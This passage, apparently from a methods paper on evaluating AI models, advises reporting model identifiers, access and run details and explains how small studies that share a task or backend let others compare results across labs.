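- the facets that the study held constant and that seem most likely to change the result

Most of these facts are already in the logs, so reporting them takes little work. Weston and colleagues, for example, list each model's exact identifier, how they accessed it, when they ran it and how many runs it made.

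A small study can also be more useful to others if it shares a task or a backend with another study. Suppose one laboratory tests task A with backend 1, another tests task A with backend 2, and a third tests task B with backend 2. The first two results can be compared across backends and the last two across tasks, even though each laboratory paid for only one combination. The laboratories have to use the same systems, budgets and scoring rules, and differences between laboratories become another source of variation. Three studies that each used a different task and a different backend would cost just as much, but nobody could separate the effect of the task from that of the backend.
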